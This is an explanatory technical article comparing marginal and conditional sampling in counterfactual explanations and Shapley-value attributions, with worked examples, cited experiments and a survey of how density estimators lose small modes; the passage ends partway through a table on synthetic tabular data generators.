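# Marginal or conditional sampling for counterfactual explanations, and the values that marginal sampling misses

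## What does a counterfactual explanation sample, and from which distributions?

A counterfactual explanation explains one output of a model by describing how a different input would have changed it. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who is refused with an income of £30,000 and would have been accepted with £45,000. Such an explanation requires no understanding of the model's internals, which in modern machine learning can consist of millions of interdependent numbers.

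A counterfactual explanation requires a choice of alternative values. The applicant's income could have been £45,000, or zero, or four million, and the model has an output for each. Many methods draw these values at random from a distribution estimated from data, so the explanation depends on that distribution. The marginal distribution is the spread of incomes among all applicants, while the conditional distribution is the spread among applicants who share this applicant's age, occupation and address. Researchers disagree about which one an explanation should use.

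### Notation and a running example

Let $f$ be the model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ the input whose output needs explaining. The variable under examination is $x_i$, and $x_{-i}$ stands for all the remaining variables. When a method holds a whole group of variables at their actual values, $S$ denotes that group, $x_S$ its values, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ the variables outside it. Capital letters denote random draws. (Most papers in the field say "feature" where this notation has "variable".)

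Suppose an automated car brakes only if a traffic-jam warning is lit and the car ahead is stopped. The output $f$ is 1 when the automated car brakes and 0 otherwise. The warning is lit in 2% of recorded moments. The car ahead is stopped in 50% of the moments when the warning is lit and 0.1% of the moments when it is not, or about 1.1% of all moments (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001). When the car ahead is moving, its speed has a mean of 30 metres per second and a standard deviation of 4, whether or not the warning is lit.

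At the moment to be explained, the warning is lit, the car ahead is moving, and the automated car does not brake. Under the rule, the other car's speed matters, because the automated car would have braked if the car ahead had been stopped. But a score computed from sampled speeds may reflect that dependence strongly or hardly at all.

### One altered input, or an average over many

Some methods search for a single altered input. Wachter and colleagues look for an $x'$ that solves

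$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term pushes the output towards a target $y'$, such as "loan granted", and the second keeps the altered input close to the original. They solve for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the output is near enough to the target. Their suggested distance $d$ adds up the absolute changes in all the variables, each divided by that variable's median absolute deviation in the data. A variable that varies widely can therefore change more for the same increase in $d$, and the solution tends to change only a few variables.

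The formula does not require $x'$ to resemble the data. Wachter and colleagues encountered this problem when explaining a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam scores and race, coded as 0 or 1. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Rescaling the distance kept the grades much more consistent, but they also warned that it is at least as important for an altered input to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original.

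Later work in this family builds in that requirement. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) accepts an altered input only if its estimated density among cases of the target class exceeds a threshold. A high threshold keeps the search in the densest part of that class, but the search may then require larger changes or find no solution. The method uses the density estimate to filter candidates and does not average over samples.

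Other methods replace a variable with many random draws and average the model's output over them. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods as ways of simulating the removal of variables from a model and measuring the effect. These include SHAP, which computes attributions as Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple additive model to the outputs for altered versions of the input.

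Researchers disagree about whether the averaging methods should be called "counterfactual". In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) trace counterfactual explanations to a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost, which explained why a classifier had labelled a website as adult content by finding the words whose absence would have changed the label. In their usage, SHAP and LIME do not give counterfactuals, because they explain a numerical score and do not name a change that would lead to a different decision. Covert and colleagues use the word more broadly and treat removal as a simple case of counterfactual reasoning, in which one subtracts a factor and asks what would have happened without it. The broader usage is more convenient for questions about sampling, because the averaging methods are the ones that sample.

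### The candidate distributions

A method that replaces one variable and keeps the others can draw the new value from the conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_{-i})$ or from the marginal distribution $p(x_i)$. In the braking example, the conditional distribution of the other car's speed is its distribution when the warning is lit. The other car is stopped in half of the draws from this distribution, compared with about one in ninety draws from the marginal distribution.

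Sampling from a feature's marginal distribution is easy, because values can be drawn from its column in the dataset. Sampling from the conditional distribution usually requires another model or an approximation. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), which explains image classifiers, calls the marginal a "very crude approximation" of the conditional, since a pixel depends heavily on the pixels around it. The paper instead conditions each pixel on a small surrounding patch. With this change, a pixel must both affect the predicted class and be hard to predict from its neighbours to score highly.

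Replacing several variables together adds another choice, because the replaced variables may depend on each other as well as on the variables held fixed.

| Sampling distribution | Replacement values come from | Dependence on the fixed variables | Dependence among the replaced variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | $p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)$ | kept | kept |
| Marginal | $p(x_{\text{rest}})$ | broken | kept |
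| Product of marginals | $\prod_{j \notin S} p(x_j)$ | broken | broken |

Suppose a method for explaining a loan model replaces an applicant's income and occupation but holds age fixed. Sampling from the conditional distribution takes both values from applicants of the same age. Sampling from the marginal distribution takes both from one randomly chosen applicant of any age. Sampling from the product of marginals takes the income from one applicant and the occupation from another, so it may pair a surgeon's occupation with a student's income.

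The last two differ in the braking example when a method replaces both variables. If it draws them together from the recorded moments, the warning and the stopped car coincide in 1% of draws (0.02 × 0.5), and the average output is 0.01. If it draws them separately, they coincide in only 0.022% of draws (0.02 × 0.011), and the average output falls by a factor of roughly 45, although neither variable's own distribution has changed.

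The literature uses "marginal" both for the joint distribution of the replaced variables and for the product of their separate marginals. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, mean the joint distribution, which preserves the dependence among the replaced variables. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes marginal removal as replacing a feature with a draw from that feature's own marginal distribution, which amounts to the product of marginals if it is applied to several features separately. The two distributions are identical for a single variable, so a definition stated for one variable does not show which one is meant. Even careful readers classify the same method differently. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, take their replacement values from a whole vector drawn from the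 joint distribution, yet Covert and colleagues list the method under the product of marginals.

According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), Shapley values computed with the conditional distribution are also called "observational", and those computed with the marginal distribution are also called "interventional". The second name comes from reading the replacement of values as an intervention on the model's inputs, not on the things in the world that those inputs describe.

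If all the variables are independent of one another, the three distributions are the same. The marginal equals the conditional under a weaker assumption, that the replaced variables are independent of the fixed ones, even if the replaced variables depend on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that this milder assumption may be why the marginal is more common in practice than the product of marginals. When the variables do depend on each other, the averages over these distributions generally differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the choice of what to average as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

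A marginal distribution also depends on the data it is taken over. *Do Not Explain Without Context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) explains a model's valuation of a football goalkeeper with a reflexes score of 82. His reflexes raised his predicted value a great deal relative to all players, raised it less relative to other goalkeepers, and lowered it relative to the most highly valued goalkeepers. All three calculations are correct, and they differ only in the reference population. Restricting the population to goalkeepers is a step towards the conditional distribution, because it conditions on one fact about the player, his position.

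### From samples to a score

The simplest summary is the average-change score, the mean change in the output when one variable is redrawn and the rest stay put:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_i', x_{-i})\big] - f(x),$$

where $X_i'$ comes from the sampling distribution. It measures how far the output would move, on average, if the actual value of $x_i$ gave way to a sampled one. (Covert and colleagues write it with the opposite sign, as the output with the variable minus the output without it. Where the output can move both up and down, changes may cancel, and taking absolute values prevents that.) For a yes-or-no output, the size of the score is simply the probability that a redraw flips the decision. Datta and colleagues call a variable "pivotal" when this happens.

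One example of the group version is a system that screens applicants for a moving company and approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, the number approved does not change. Replacing their recorded weight-lifting ability in the same way raises women's hiring by 20%. Gender and lifting ability are correlated in the data, but replacing each one separately shows that the system uses lifting ability, not gender.

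In the automated car example, the warning stays lit, so the car brakes exactly when the sampled speed of the other car is that of a stopped car. Under the conditional distribution, that happens in half the draws, and the average-change score of the other car's speed is 0.5. Under the marginal distribution, the score is 0.011. The scores differ by a factor of about 45, although the model, the moment and the question are the same.

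The average-change score makes no allowance for how much the variable and the output vary in the first place. The correlation score does:

$$\rho_i = \operatorname{corr}\big(X_i', f(X')\big),$$

computed across the sampled alternatives $X'$. It measures how closely the output tracks the variable over those alternatives, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score comes from psychology, where Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, proposed it as a model of how people pick out one cause among many. In their version the other variables vary across the alternatives as well.

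One of their examples is a game in which a player draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins only if both are coloured. In the first box one ball in ten is green, in the second four in ten are blue, and the rest are black. If the alternatives follow these odds, switching the first ball from black to green raises the chance of winning by 0.4 on average, and switching the second from black to blue raises it by 0.1. Multiplying each effect by the standard deviation of its cause and dividing by that of the outcome gives correlations of about 0.61 and 0.25. The rescaled effect equals the plain correlation as long as no third variable influences both the cause and the outcome. In the braking example, the rescaled score depends on the 30 metres per second and the standard deviation of 4, whereas the average-change score depends only on how often the sampled car is stopped.

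Shapley values, the most widely used summary among the methods that Covert and colleagues collected, were devised in game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the variables in $S$ keep their actual values and the others are drawn from the sampling distribution. The Shapley value of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

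with $D$ the set of all $d$ variables. It measures how much the average output shifts when the model receives the actual value of $x_i$, averaged over all the orders in which the variables could be revealed. The fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $i$. When $i$ comes last, the bracket is the average-change score with its sign reversed, so the Shapley value contains that score as one of its terms.

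With two variables there are only two orders, and the braking example can be worked through by hand.

| | Conditional | Marginal | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing revealed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Average output, warning revealed | 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Average output, speed revealed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, both revealed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the speed | −0.255 | −0.010 | −0.006 |
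| Shapley value of the warning | 0.245 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

Under the conditional, revealing the speed first lowers the expected output from 0.01 to 0, and revealing it after the warning lowers it from 0.5 to 0. The mean of the two changes is −0.255, which is negative because a moving car ahead counted against braking. In each column the two Shapley values add up, apart from rounding, to the actual output minus the average output with nothing revealed, which is −0.01 under both the conditional and the marginal. Under the conditional, the two attributions are large and almost cancel, while under the marginal, the speed has a small attribution and the warning has almost none.

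The example is built to make the gap wide, and on ordinary datasets it can be narrower. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) replaced marginal sampling with draws from the 20, 50 or 200 most similar cases, a rough form of conditional sampling, and found that the rankings of the variables changed moderately. On all four datasets, drawing from 200 neighbours gave rankings closer to the marginal ones than drawing from 20 did, as expected, because a larger neighbourhood resembles the whole dataset more closely. The paper keeps marginal sampling as its default, on the view that it describes how the model responds to a changed variable, while conditional sampling describes effects within the data distribution. It recommends reporting both when variables are strongly correlated.

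## Why sample a variable conditional on the others?

Researchers give three main reasons for conditioning on the other variables. Marginal draws include alternatives that could hardly have occurred in the case at hand, produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, and can hide the model's reliance on information that reaches it through correlated variables.

### Alternatives that fit the case

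An explanation of one output concerns one case, so it seems natural to consider only what could have happened in that case. In the braking example, marginal sampling draws mostly from moments when the warning is off. The car ahead is rarely stopped in those moments, but that has little bearing on a moment when the warning is lit.

One of the earliest methods for explaining single predictions had a conditional target. In 2008, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) recounts, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed to measure a variable's relevance by how far a prediction changes when the variable's value is unknown. Few classifiers accept a missing value, and retraining the classifier without the variable takes time. They therefore averaged over the values that the variable could have had. For a class $c$,

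$$p(c \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{x_i} p(x_i \mid x_{-i})\; p(c \mid x_{-i}, x_i).$$

The weights in this sum are conditional probabilities, which are hard to estimate with many variables, so Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko replaced them with the marginal $p(x_i)$. Marginal sampling therefore began in this line of work as an approximation to the conditional average. Their final score, called the weight of evidence, is the log odds of the class with the variable known minus the log odds with it unknown.

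*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* applied the method, known as prediction difference analysis, to images and replaced the shortcut with a closer approximation. The procedure removes a 10-by-10-pixel patch and draws a new one from a multivariate normal distribution, conditioned on the other pixels in the surrounding 14-by-14 square. It averages the classifier's output over ten draws, then moves the patch along until it has covered the image. Each pixel receives the average score of all the patches that contained it.

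This approximation assumes that a pixel depends mostly on its near neighbours, and that this dependence is the same everywhere in an image. If the patch covers a bird's eye, the 96 surrounding pixels may indicate feathers, but the beak and body don't affect the sample. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) criticises the method for this, because the same patch can mean different things in different contexts. The second assumption is also doubtful for some images. On brain scans, also conditioning on the patch's location made the results slightly easier to interpret.

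For the marginal comparison, the replacement patches came from the same location in other images. On pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high scores to many pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, while conditional sampling concentrated the scores on the object. This evidence is visual and comes from only a few images. Sharper score maps are also not necessarily more faithful, since the classifier may rely on some of the predictable pixels that conditional sampling gives lower scores.

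In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) ran a test with a known right answer. They generated 10,000 points of 20 numbers each. In 99% of the points, all 20 numbers lie near 0 or all lie near 1. The remaining 1% are outliers, in which the first five numbers lie near the opposite value from the other fifteen. An outlier is unusual only because its first five numbers don't match the rest. Each number on its own is ordinary, since values near 0 and near 1 are equally common.

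An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, classified every point correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five variables received the five largest Shapley values. With marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. With conditional sampling, the error rate was far lower at every noise level. Marginal sampling can produce these errors when it holds a few of the ordinary variables near 1 and takes the rest from a random data point. About half the time, the new values lie near 0, and the composite looks like an outlier even though the five abnormal values are gone. The explanation then attributes part of the outlier classification to the ordinary variables.

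The test favours conditional sampling in two ways. First, the fact to be explained is a broken dependence between variables, which marginal sampling ignores by design. Second, Frye and colleagues could compute the conditional distribution exactly because they had specified how the data were generated.

Their next example concerns global Shapley values, which average over many cases and divide the model's accuracy among the variables. The example has two yes-or-no variables, which they suggest reading as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment. The model predicts mortality.

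| Disease | Treatment | Predicted mortality | Share of the data | Share when each variable comes from its marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Light | 0.2 | 45% | 25% |
| Mild | Intensive | 0.1 | 5% | 25% |
| Severe | Light | 0.9 | 5% | 25% |
| Severe | Intensive | 0.8 | 45% | 25% |

Under marginal sampling, the global Shapley value of treatment is about −0.02, as if knowing the treatment made the model less accurate. Under conditional sampling, it is about 0.05. The difference comes from the two rare combinations. For a patient with severe disease, marginal sampling assigns light treatment half the time and gives an average predicted mortality of 0.85. Conditional sampling gives 0.81, which is the actual mortality among such patients. The marginal value is negative partly because accuracy is measured as the average probability that the model gives to the true outcome. This measure gives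 higher scores to exaggerated predictions, so 0.85 scores higher than the correct 0.81.

The same pattern appeared in real data on abalone, a kind of shellfish. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to classify the animals as younger or older than the median age from eight physical measurements, including four weights and three lengths that are tightly correlated. One measurement had a large negative global value under marginal sampling, but none did under conditional sampling. On handwritten digits, which have more dimensions, conditional explanations showed the pen strokes clearly, while marginal ones spread weaker scores over the whole digit region. Marginal sampling produced informative outputs only when it held most pixels fixed, because otherwise the composite images hardly resembled digits. As with the ostrich and the saxophone, the judgement that the conditional pictures are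 better is based on how they look.

None of these experiments can establish which alternatives are relevant, because that depends on what the person asking wants to know. Woźnica and colleagues illustrate this with a credit model and a customer who defaulted. When the customer was compared with all applicants, monthly income mattered most. When the customer was compared with other defaulters, income mattered less than late payments and the use of revolving credit, and the effect of revolving credit changed sign. They prefer the comparison with defaulters for answering the bank's question of why the model had not given this customer a higher risk. But that comparison conditions on the outcome, not on the customer's other characteristics. The relevance argument supports choosing alternatives to suit the question, and conditioning on every other variable is only one way to do so.

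### Predictions far from the training data

Marginal sampling can also create combinations that do not exist. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status among the records produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with three inputs, where the third is the product of the first two. A marginal draw of the third input will almost never equal that product. The training data do not constrain the model's output for such inputs, but the output still enters the score.

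Hooker and colleagues studied this problem in permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error rises when an analyst shuffles one variable's column in the data. Each shuffled value is a draw from the marginal distribution. They simulated data from a known formula with ten variables,

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \varepsilon,$$

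where every variable is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. All the variables are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation parameter is either 0 or 0.9. The coefficients give the right ranking: $x_1$ to $x_5$ should tie, below $x_9$ and $x_{10}$.

The paper's first version, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), reports averages over 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 observations each. With no correlation, a linear model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a small neural network all ranked the variables correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often above $x_9$. The linear model still ranked them correctly. For a linear model fitted by least squares, permutation importance depends only on a variable's coefficient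 and spread, so correlation doesn't affect it.

More data reduced the inflation but did not always remove it. Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. The inflation disappeared in the larger samples when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, the average rank of the two variables fell but stayed at 5 or above, although the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

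To find the cause, they reduced the problem to two variables with a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome that depends only on $x_1$. Nearly all the data then lie along a diagonal, while the shuffled points fill the whole square. The random forest's output depended only on $x_1$ along the diagonal, but it also changed with $x_2$ in the empty corners. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training points that share a region with the query, and a region that reaches into an empty corner gets its points from one end of the diagonal or the other. Some trees therefore return the average for points with a similar $x_1$, and others the average for points with a similar $x_2$. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data gave widely different predictions in the corners, which raised the apparent importance of both variables.

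Hooker and Mentch compared several remedies, including drawing the variable from its conditional distribution and retraining the model without it. All gave the same ranking, apart from random variation, and all lowered the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when the two were correlated. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when the model was retrained after each shuffle.

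In these results, Hooker and colleagues treat the importance score of a fitted model as an estimate of the score that the true formula would have received, and show that the estimate is biased. They set aside what they call a "model audit", in which the analyst takes the fitted model as given and only wants to summarise its behaviour. An explanation of a single output is usually closer to an audit. If a forest responds to $x_2$ in the empty corners, that response is part of the forest's behaviour, even though it is a poor guide to the process that generated the data. To apply to such explanations, the extrapolation argument also needs the premise that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs does not matter for explaining its output on a possible one.

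Models don't always behave oddly on off-distribution inputs. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues repeated the ten-variable simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). At a correlation of 0.9, the forest's scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ again rose, but the neural network's scores, like the linear model's, stayed close to their values in the independent case. The network explained about 99% of the variance in new data. It had apparently learned the linear formula well enough that its predictions stayed close to the formula even in the corners with no data.

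On a standard dataset of Boston house prices, the forest was the least affected model and a linear regression was the most affected. The regression included products of pairs of variables, which can become very large for unusual combinations. It explained about 92% of the variance in the test data, but under marginal sampling the variable for land zoned for large plots had an importance of about 220, more than twice the total variance of the prices. Borgonovo and colleagues got 0.72 with one conditional method and 54 with another, so the choice of estimator also matters. For one house with a predicted price of $6,000, the property-tax rate had a SHAP value of $448,000, and the predictions used to compute that average included one of about −$1 million.

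Whether extrapolation makes a score unreliable therefore depends on the model and the data, and an analyst can check for it. Borgonovo and colleagues plot the model's predictions for the original and the altered inputs and look for values far outside the normal range. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test to detect permutation scores that extrapolation has made unreliable.

Conditional sampling does not always prevent off-distribution inputs. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) considers a simple version that sorts the data into bins by the other variables and shuffles only within each bin. With many variables the bins have to be wide, so shuffling within them can still produce off-distribution inputs. Conditional scores can also greatly understate the importance of highly correlated variables. In the ten-variable simulation, the correct conditional importance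 of $x_1$ drops from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with $x_2$ rises to 0.9, although its coefficient is still 1. In a synthetic test with correlated variables, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* found that marginal sampling identified the true pair of variables more accurately than conditional sampling did.

### Information that arrives through other variables

A lender that doesn't record race can still discriminate by it, for instance by refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Kumar and colleagues cite redlining when they describe the case for attributing "indirect influence". If a variable helps to predict the inputs that a model uses, then learning its value changes the expected output. Conditional sampling captures that change, whereas marginal sampling assigns no influence to a variable if replacing it alone never alters the output.

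Frye and colleagues put the point algebraically. Suppose that the other inputs determine a person's sex, $x_1$, exactly, through some function $\psi$. Anyone can then rewrite the model $f$ as

$$\tilde f(x_2, \dots, x_d) = f\big(\psi(x_2, \dots, x_d),\, x_2, \dots, x_d\big).$$

The new model has no input for sex, but it gives the same output as the old one for every real person. The marginal attribution of sex is zero in the new model, whatever it was in the old one. The conditional attributions of the two models are identical, because conditional sampling only evaluates them on inputs where they agree.

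In practice the other inputs rarely determine a sensitive variable exactly, so Frye and colleagues tested an approximate version on census data. They trained a neural network on records of about 49,000 people from 1994 to predict from 13 variables whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty on any change in its output when only the recorded sex changed. The second model made the same prediction as the first for more than 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. The marginal attribution of sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions remained similar for the two models. (Developers can use the same weakness to deceive an auditor deliberately.)

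The marginal score correctly indicates that the second model had stopped responding to the recorded sex. The conditional score indicates that the model's predictions still varied with sex in the population, which matters to someone worried about unequal outcomes. But the conditional score alone does not show that the model was using the other variables as a substitute for sex. Sex would also have a non-zero conditional attribution in a model that used only working hours, if men and women worked different hours. Critics object to conditioning because it gives credit to variables the model does not use, as in this example.

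An experiment on drug use makes clearer what conditional attributions measure. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no variables about other drugs. There were so few possible combinations that they could take each conditional draw from a real person who matched on the fixed variables, without modeling the distribution. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of variables and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions but not with its marginal ones.

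Theory predicts this agreement for an accurate model. If $f$ gives the true probability of the outcome, its average over the conditional distribution given $x_S$ is the probability of the outcome given $x_S$. The Shapley values then describe how well each variable predicts the outcome, which is largely a fact about the data. Two models that agree on all the data receive the same conditional explanation, even if one uses a person's sex and the other uses occupation as a proxy for it. Those models would respond differently to a corrected record, and they could make different decisions in a population where men and women held the same jobs.

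## Which relevant values does marginal sampling miss?

A contextually relevant value is one that is rare in the data as a whole, is likely in the case at hand, and would change the model's output. In the braking example, this value is a speed of zero for the car ahead, which is stopped in only 1.1% of all moments but in half of those when the warning is lit. Marginal sampling can miss this value because the sample is too small, the estimated distribution leaves the value out, or the value carries too little weight when it does appear.

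### Rarity, fitting and weight

If a value has probability $p$, then $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A sample of 50 marginal draws contains no stopped car 58% of the time. The average-change score is then exactly 0, as if the other car's speed made no difference, and the correlation score is undefined because the output never varies. Another 32% of samples contain exactly one stopped car and give an average-change score of 0.02, almost twice the true marginal score. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one stopped car, we need 272 marginal draws but only 5 conditional ones.

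An analyst who draws 100 moments once and reuses them for every explanation has a one-in-three chance of leaving stopped cars out of all the explanations. Relevant values also become rarer when a method replaces several variables. A method that redraws the warning and the speed together needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of combining a lit warning with a stopped car, but it needs about 13,600 if it redraws them separately. More draws solve this problem. If a variable has few possible values, a method can avoid the problem altogether by running the model once for each value and weighting the outputs by the values' probabilities.

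More draws do not help if the sampling distribution leaves the value out. Many methods draw from a density estimate, which is a distribution fitted to the recorded values, rather than from the values themselves. A Gaussian fitted to all the speeds, whether the warning was on or off, has a mean of 29.7 metres per second and a standard deviation of 5.1. Speeds below 1 metre per second are at least 5.7 standard deviations below that mean, so the Gaussian gives them a probability of about 7 in a billion.

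| Speeds drawn from | Probability of a stopped car | Chance that 50 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution | 50% | below one in a trillion | 5 |
| Marginal distribution | 1.1% | 58% | 272 |
| Gaussian fitted to the pooled speeds | 0.0000007% | almost 100% | about 410 million |

A larger dataset would not change the Gaussian's result, because it would only make the estimates of the same mean and standard deviation more precise. A more flexible estimate, such as a mixture of two distributions, would change it, because one component could represent moving cars and the other stopped cars.

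Even with a perfect estimate of the marginal distribution and unlimited draws, stopped cars would still receive too little weight, because they are rare in that distribution. The average-change score would stay at 0.011 instead of 0.5.

The effect of the low weight depends on the score. If only the speed is redrawn, the correlation score is −0.62 under the marginal distribution and −0.98 under the conditional one, a much smaller gap than the factor of 45 between the average-change scores. The correlation score divides by the variation in the output, which is also small when stopped cars are rare. This offsets much of the effect of the low weight, but only if the sample contains some stopped cars.

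### Why density estimators lose small modes

A mode is a region where the data cluster. The recorded speeds have a large mode around 30 metres per second and a small one at zero. *Evaluating Generative Models for Tabular Data* (2025) uses "mode drop" when a model fails to generate some of the modes in the data, and "mode collapse" when it generates only one or a few.

Most density estimators maximise likelihood, the probability that the fitted distribution gives to the data. With unlimited data, as *Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Learning Gaussian Mixture Models* (2017) shows, this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution $p$ to the estimate $q$:

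$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is infinite if $q$ gives no probability to a value that occurs, so maximum likelihood penalises ruling out a mode. But it weights each value by its frequency, so a large relative error in a small mode has little effect. An estimate that gives stopped cars a tenth of their true probability lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.015. Overstating the standard deviation of the moving cars' speeds by 14% lowers it by about the same amount. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that when a model pools data from different groups, tuning it for average prediction can hide errors for a small subgroup.

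Some models minimise the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, usually because they have a formula for the target density but no samples from it. This version hardly penalises missing modes. An estimate that covers the moving cars perfectly and leaves out the stopped ones has a divergence of only 0.011. In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) trained simple models this way on data with equally common modes. Some runs settled permanently on solutions that missed modes, although the models could represent all of them.

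Kernel density estimates blur small modes. They replace each recorded value with a bump of a set width, called the bandwidth, and average the bumps. Choosing the bandwidth by average log-likelihood again minimises the KL divergence over the whole dataset, as *Accurate photometric redshift probability density estimation* (2015) explains. A common rule of thumb instead sets the bandwidth to 1.06 times the standard deviation, divided by the fifth root of the number of observations. For 1,000 recorded moments, that gives about 1.35 metres per second. The bumps centred on stopped cars then put half of their mass at negative speeds and another 23% above 1 metre per second. A much narrower bandwidth would suit the stopped cars but make the curve for the moving cars jagged.

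Variational autoencoders blur modes by averaging. An encoder network compresses each record into a short random code, and a decoder network reconstructs the record from the code. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the best output of a decoder with Gaussian noise for a code $z$,

$$\mu^*(z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(z \mid x)\, x]}{\mathbb{E}[q(z \mid x)]},$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the probability density with which the encoder assigns the code $z$ to the record $x$. The output is an average of all the records that could have produced the code. If one stopped car and nine cars moving at 30 metres per second are equally likely to produce it, the decoder returns a speed of 27, and the stopped car disappears.

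Generative adversarial networks (GANs) can drop modes entirely. They train a generator to produce records that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original objective trains the discriminator only to separate real from generated records. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can succeed by moving all its output just past that boundary, without covering every mode. A weak discriminator makes this easier because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, it does not detect the missing modes.

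Huang and colleagues trained a small GAN on composite images of handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common modes. With the original objective, it produced 693 of the modes. The same network produced all 1,000 when the discriminator compared each generated image with a real one. A GAN can therefore drop modes that are no rarer than the rest, and changing the objective can prevent this.

Diffusion and flow-matching models, which learn to turn random noise into data in small steps, generally cover more of the distribution. According to *GenSBI* (2026), diffusion models trained with a particular weighting are guaranteed to cover it, while flow matching only tends to do so in practice. Flow-matching models can still learn small modes late. In an experiment by Brandon and colleagues, the smallest mode held between 4% and 16% of the data, and the time needed to learn it scaled as its probability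 to the power of −0.72. By that scaling, a 4% mode would take about 2.7 times as long to learn as a 16% mode. If training stops too early, the model behaves as though the mode did not exist.

A density estimate can also mislead methods that search for a single altered input. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Shao and Kersting, 2022) first changes an input to flip the classifier's decision, then moves it towards higher estimated density to make it more realistic. On handwritten digits, this produced smooth and plausible examples. But if the estimate were the Gaussian fitted to the pooled speeds, the second step would treat a stopped car, the relevant alternative, as unrealistic and speed it up, because the density increases with speed up to 29.7 metres per second. Shao and Kersting use a more flexible estimate with separate components for each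 class, which makes this error less likely.

### What tabular generators leave out

Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, compared seven generators on four datasets. They counted how many of the categories and pairs of categories in the real data appeared at least once in the generated data. One dataset contained a million German cancer cases, described by ten variables with 718 categories in total. Two variables were a full diagnosis code and its three-digit prefix, so the researchers could also count records in which the two codes contradicted each other.

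| Generator | Type | Categories generated | Pairs generated | Records with contradictory codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivSyn | statistical | 98.0% | 94.0% | 0.08% |
| TabDDPM | diffusion | 99.8% | 93.7% | 1.1% |
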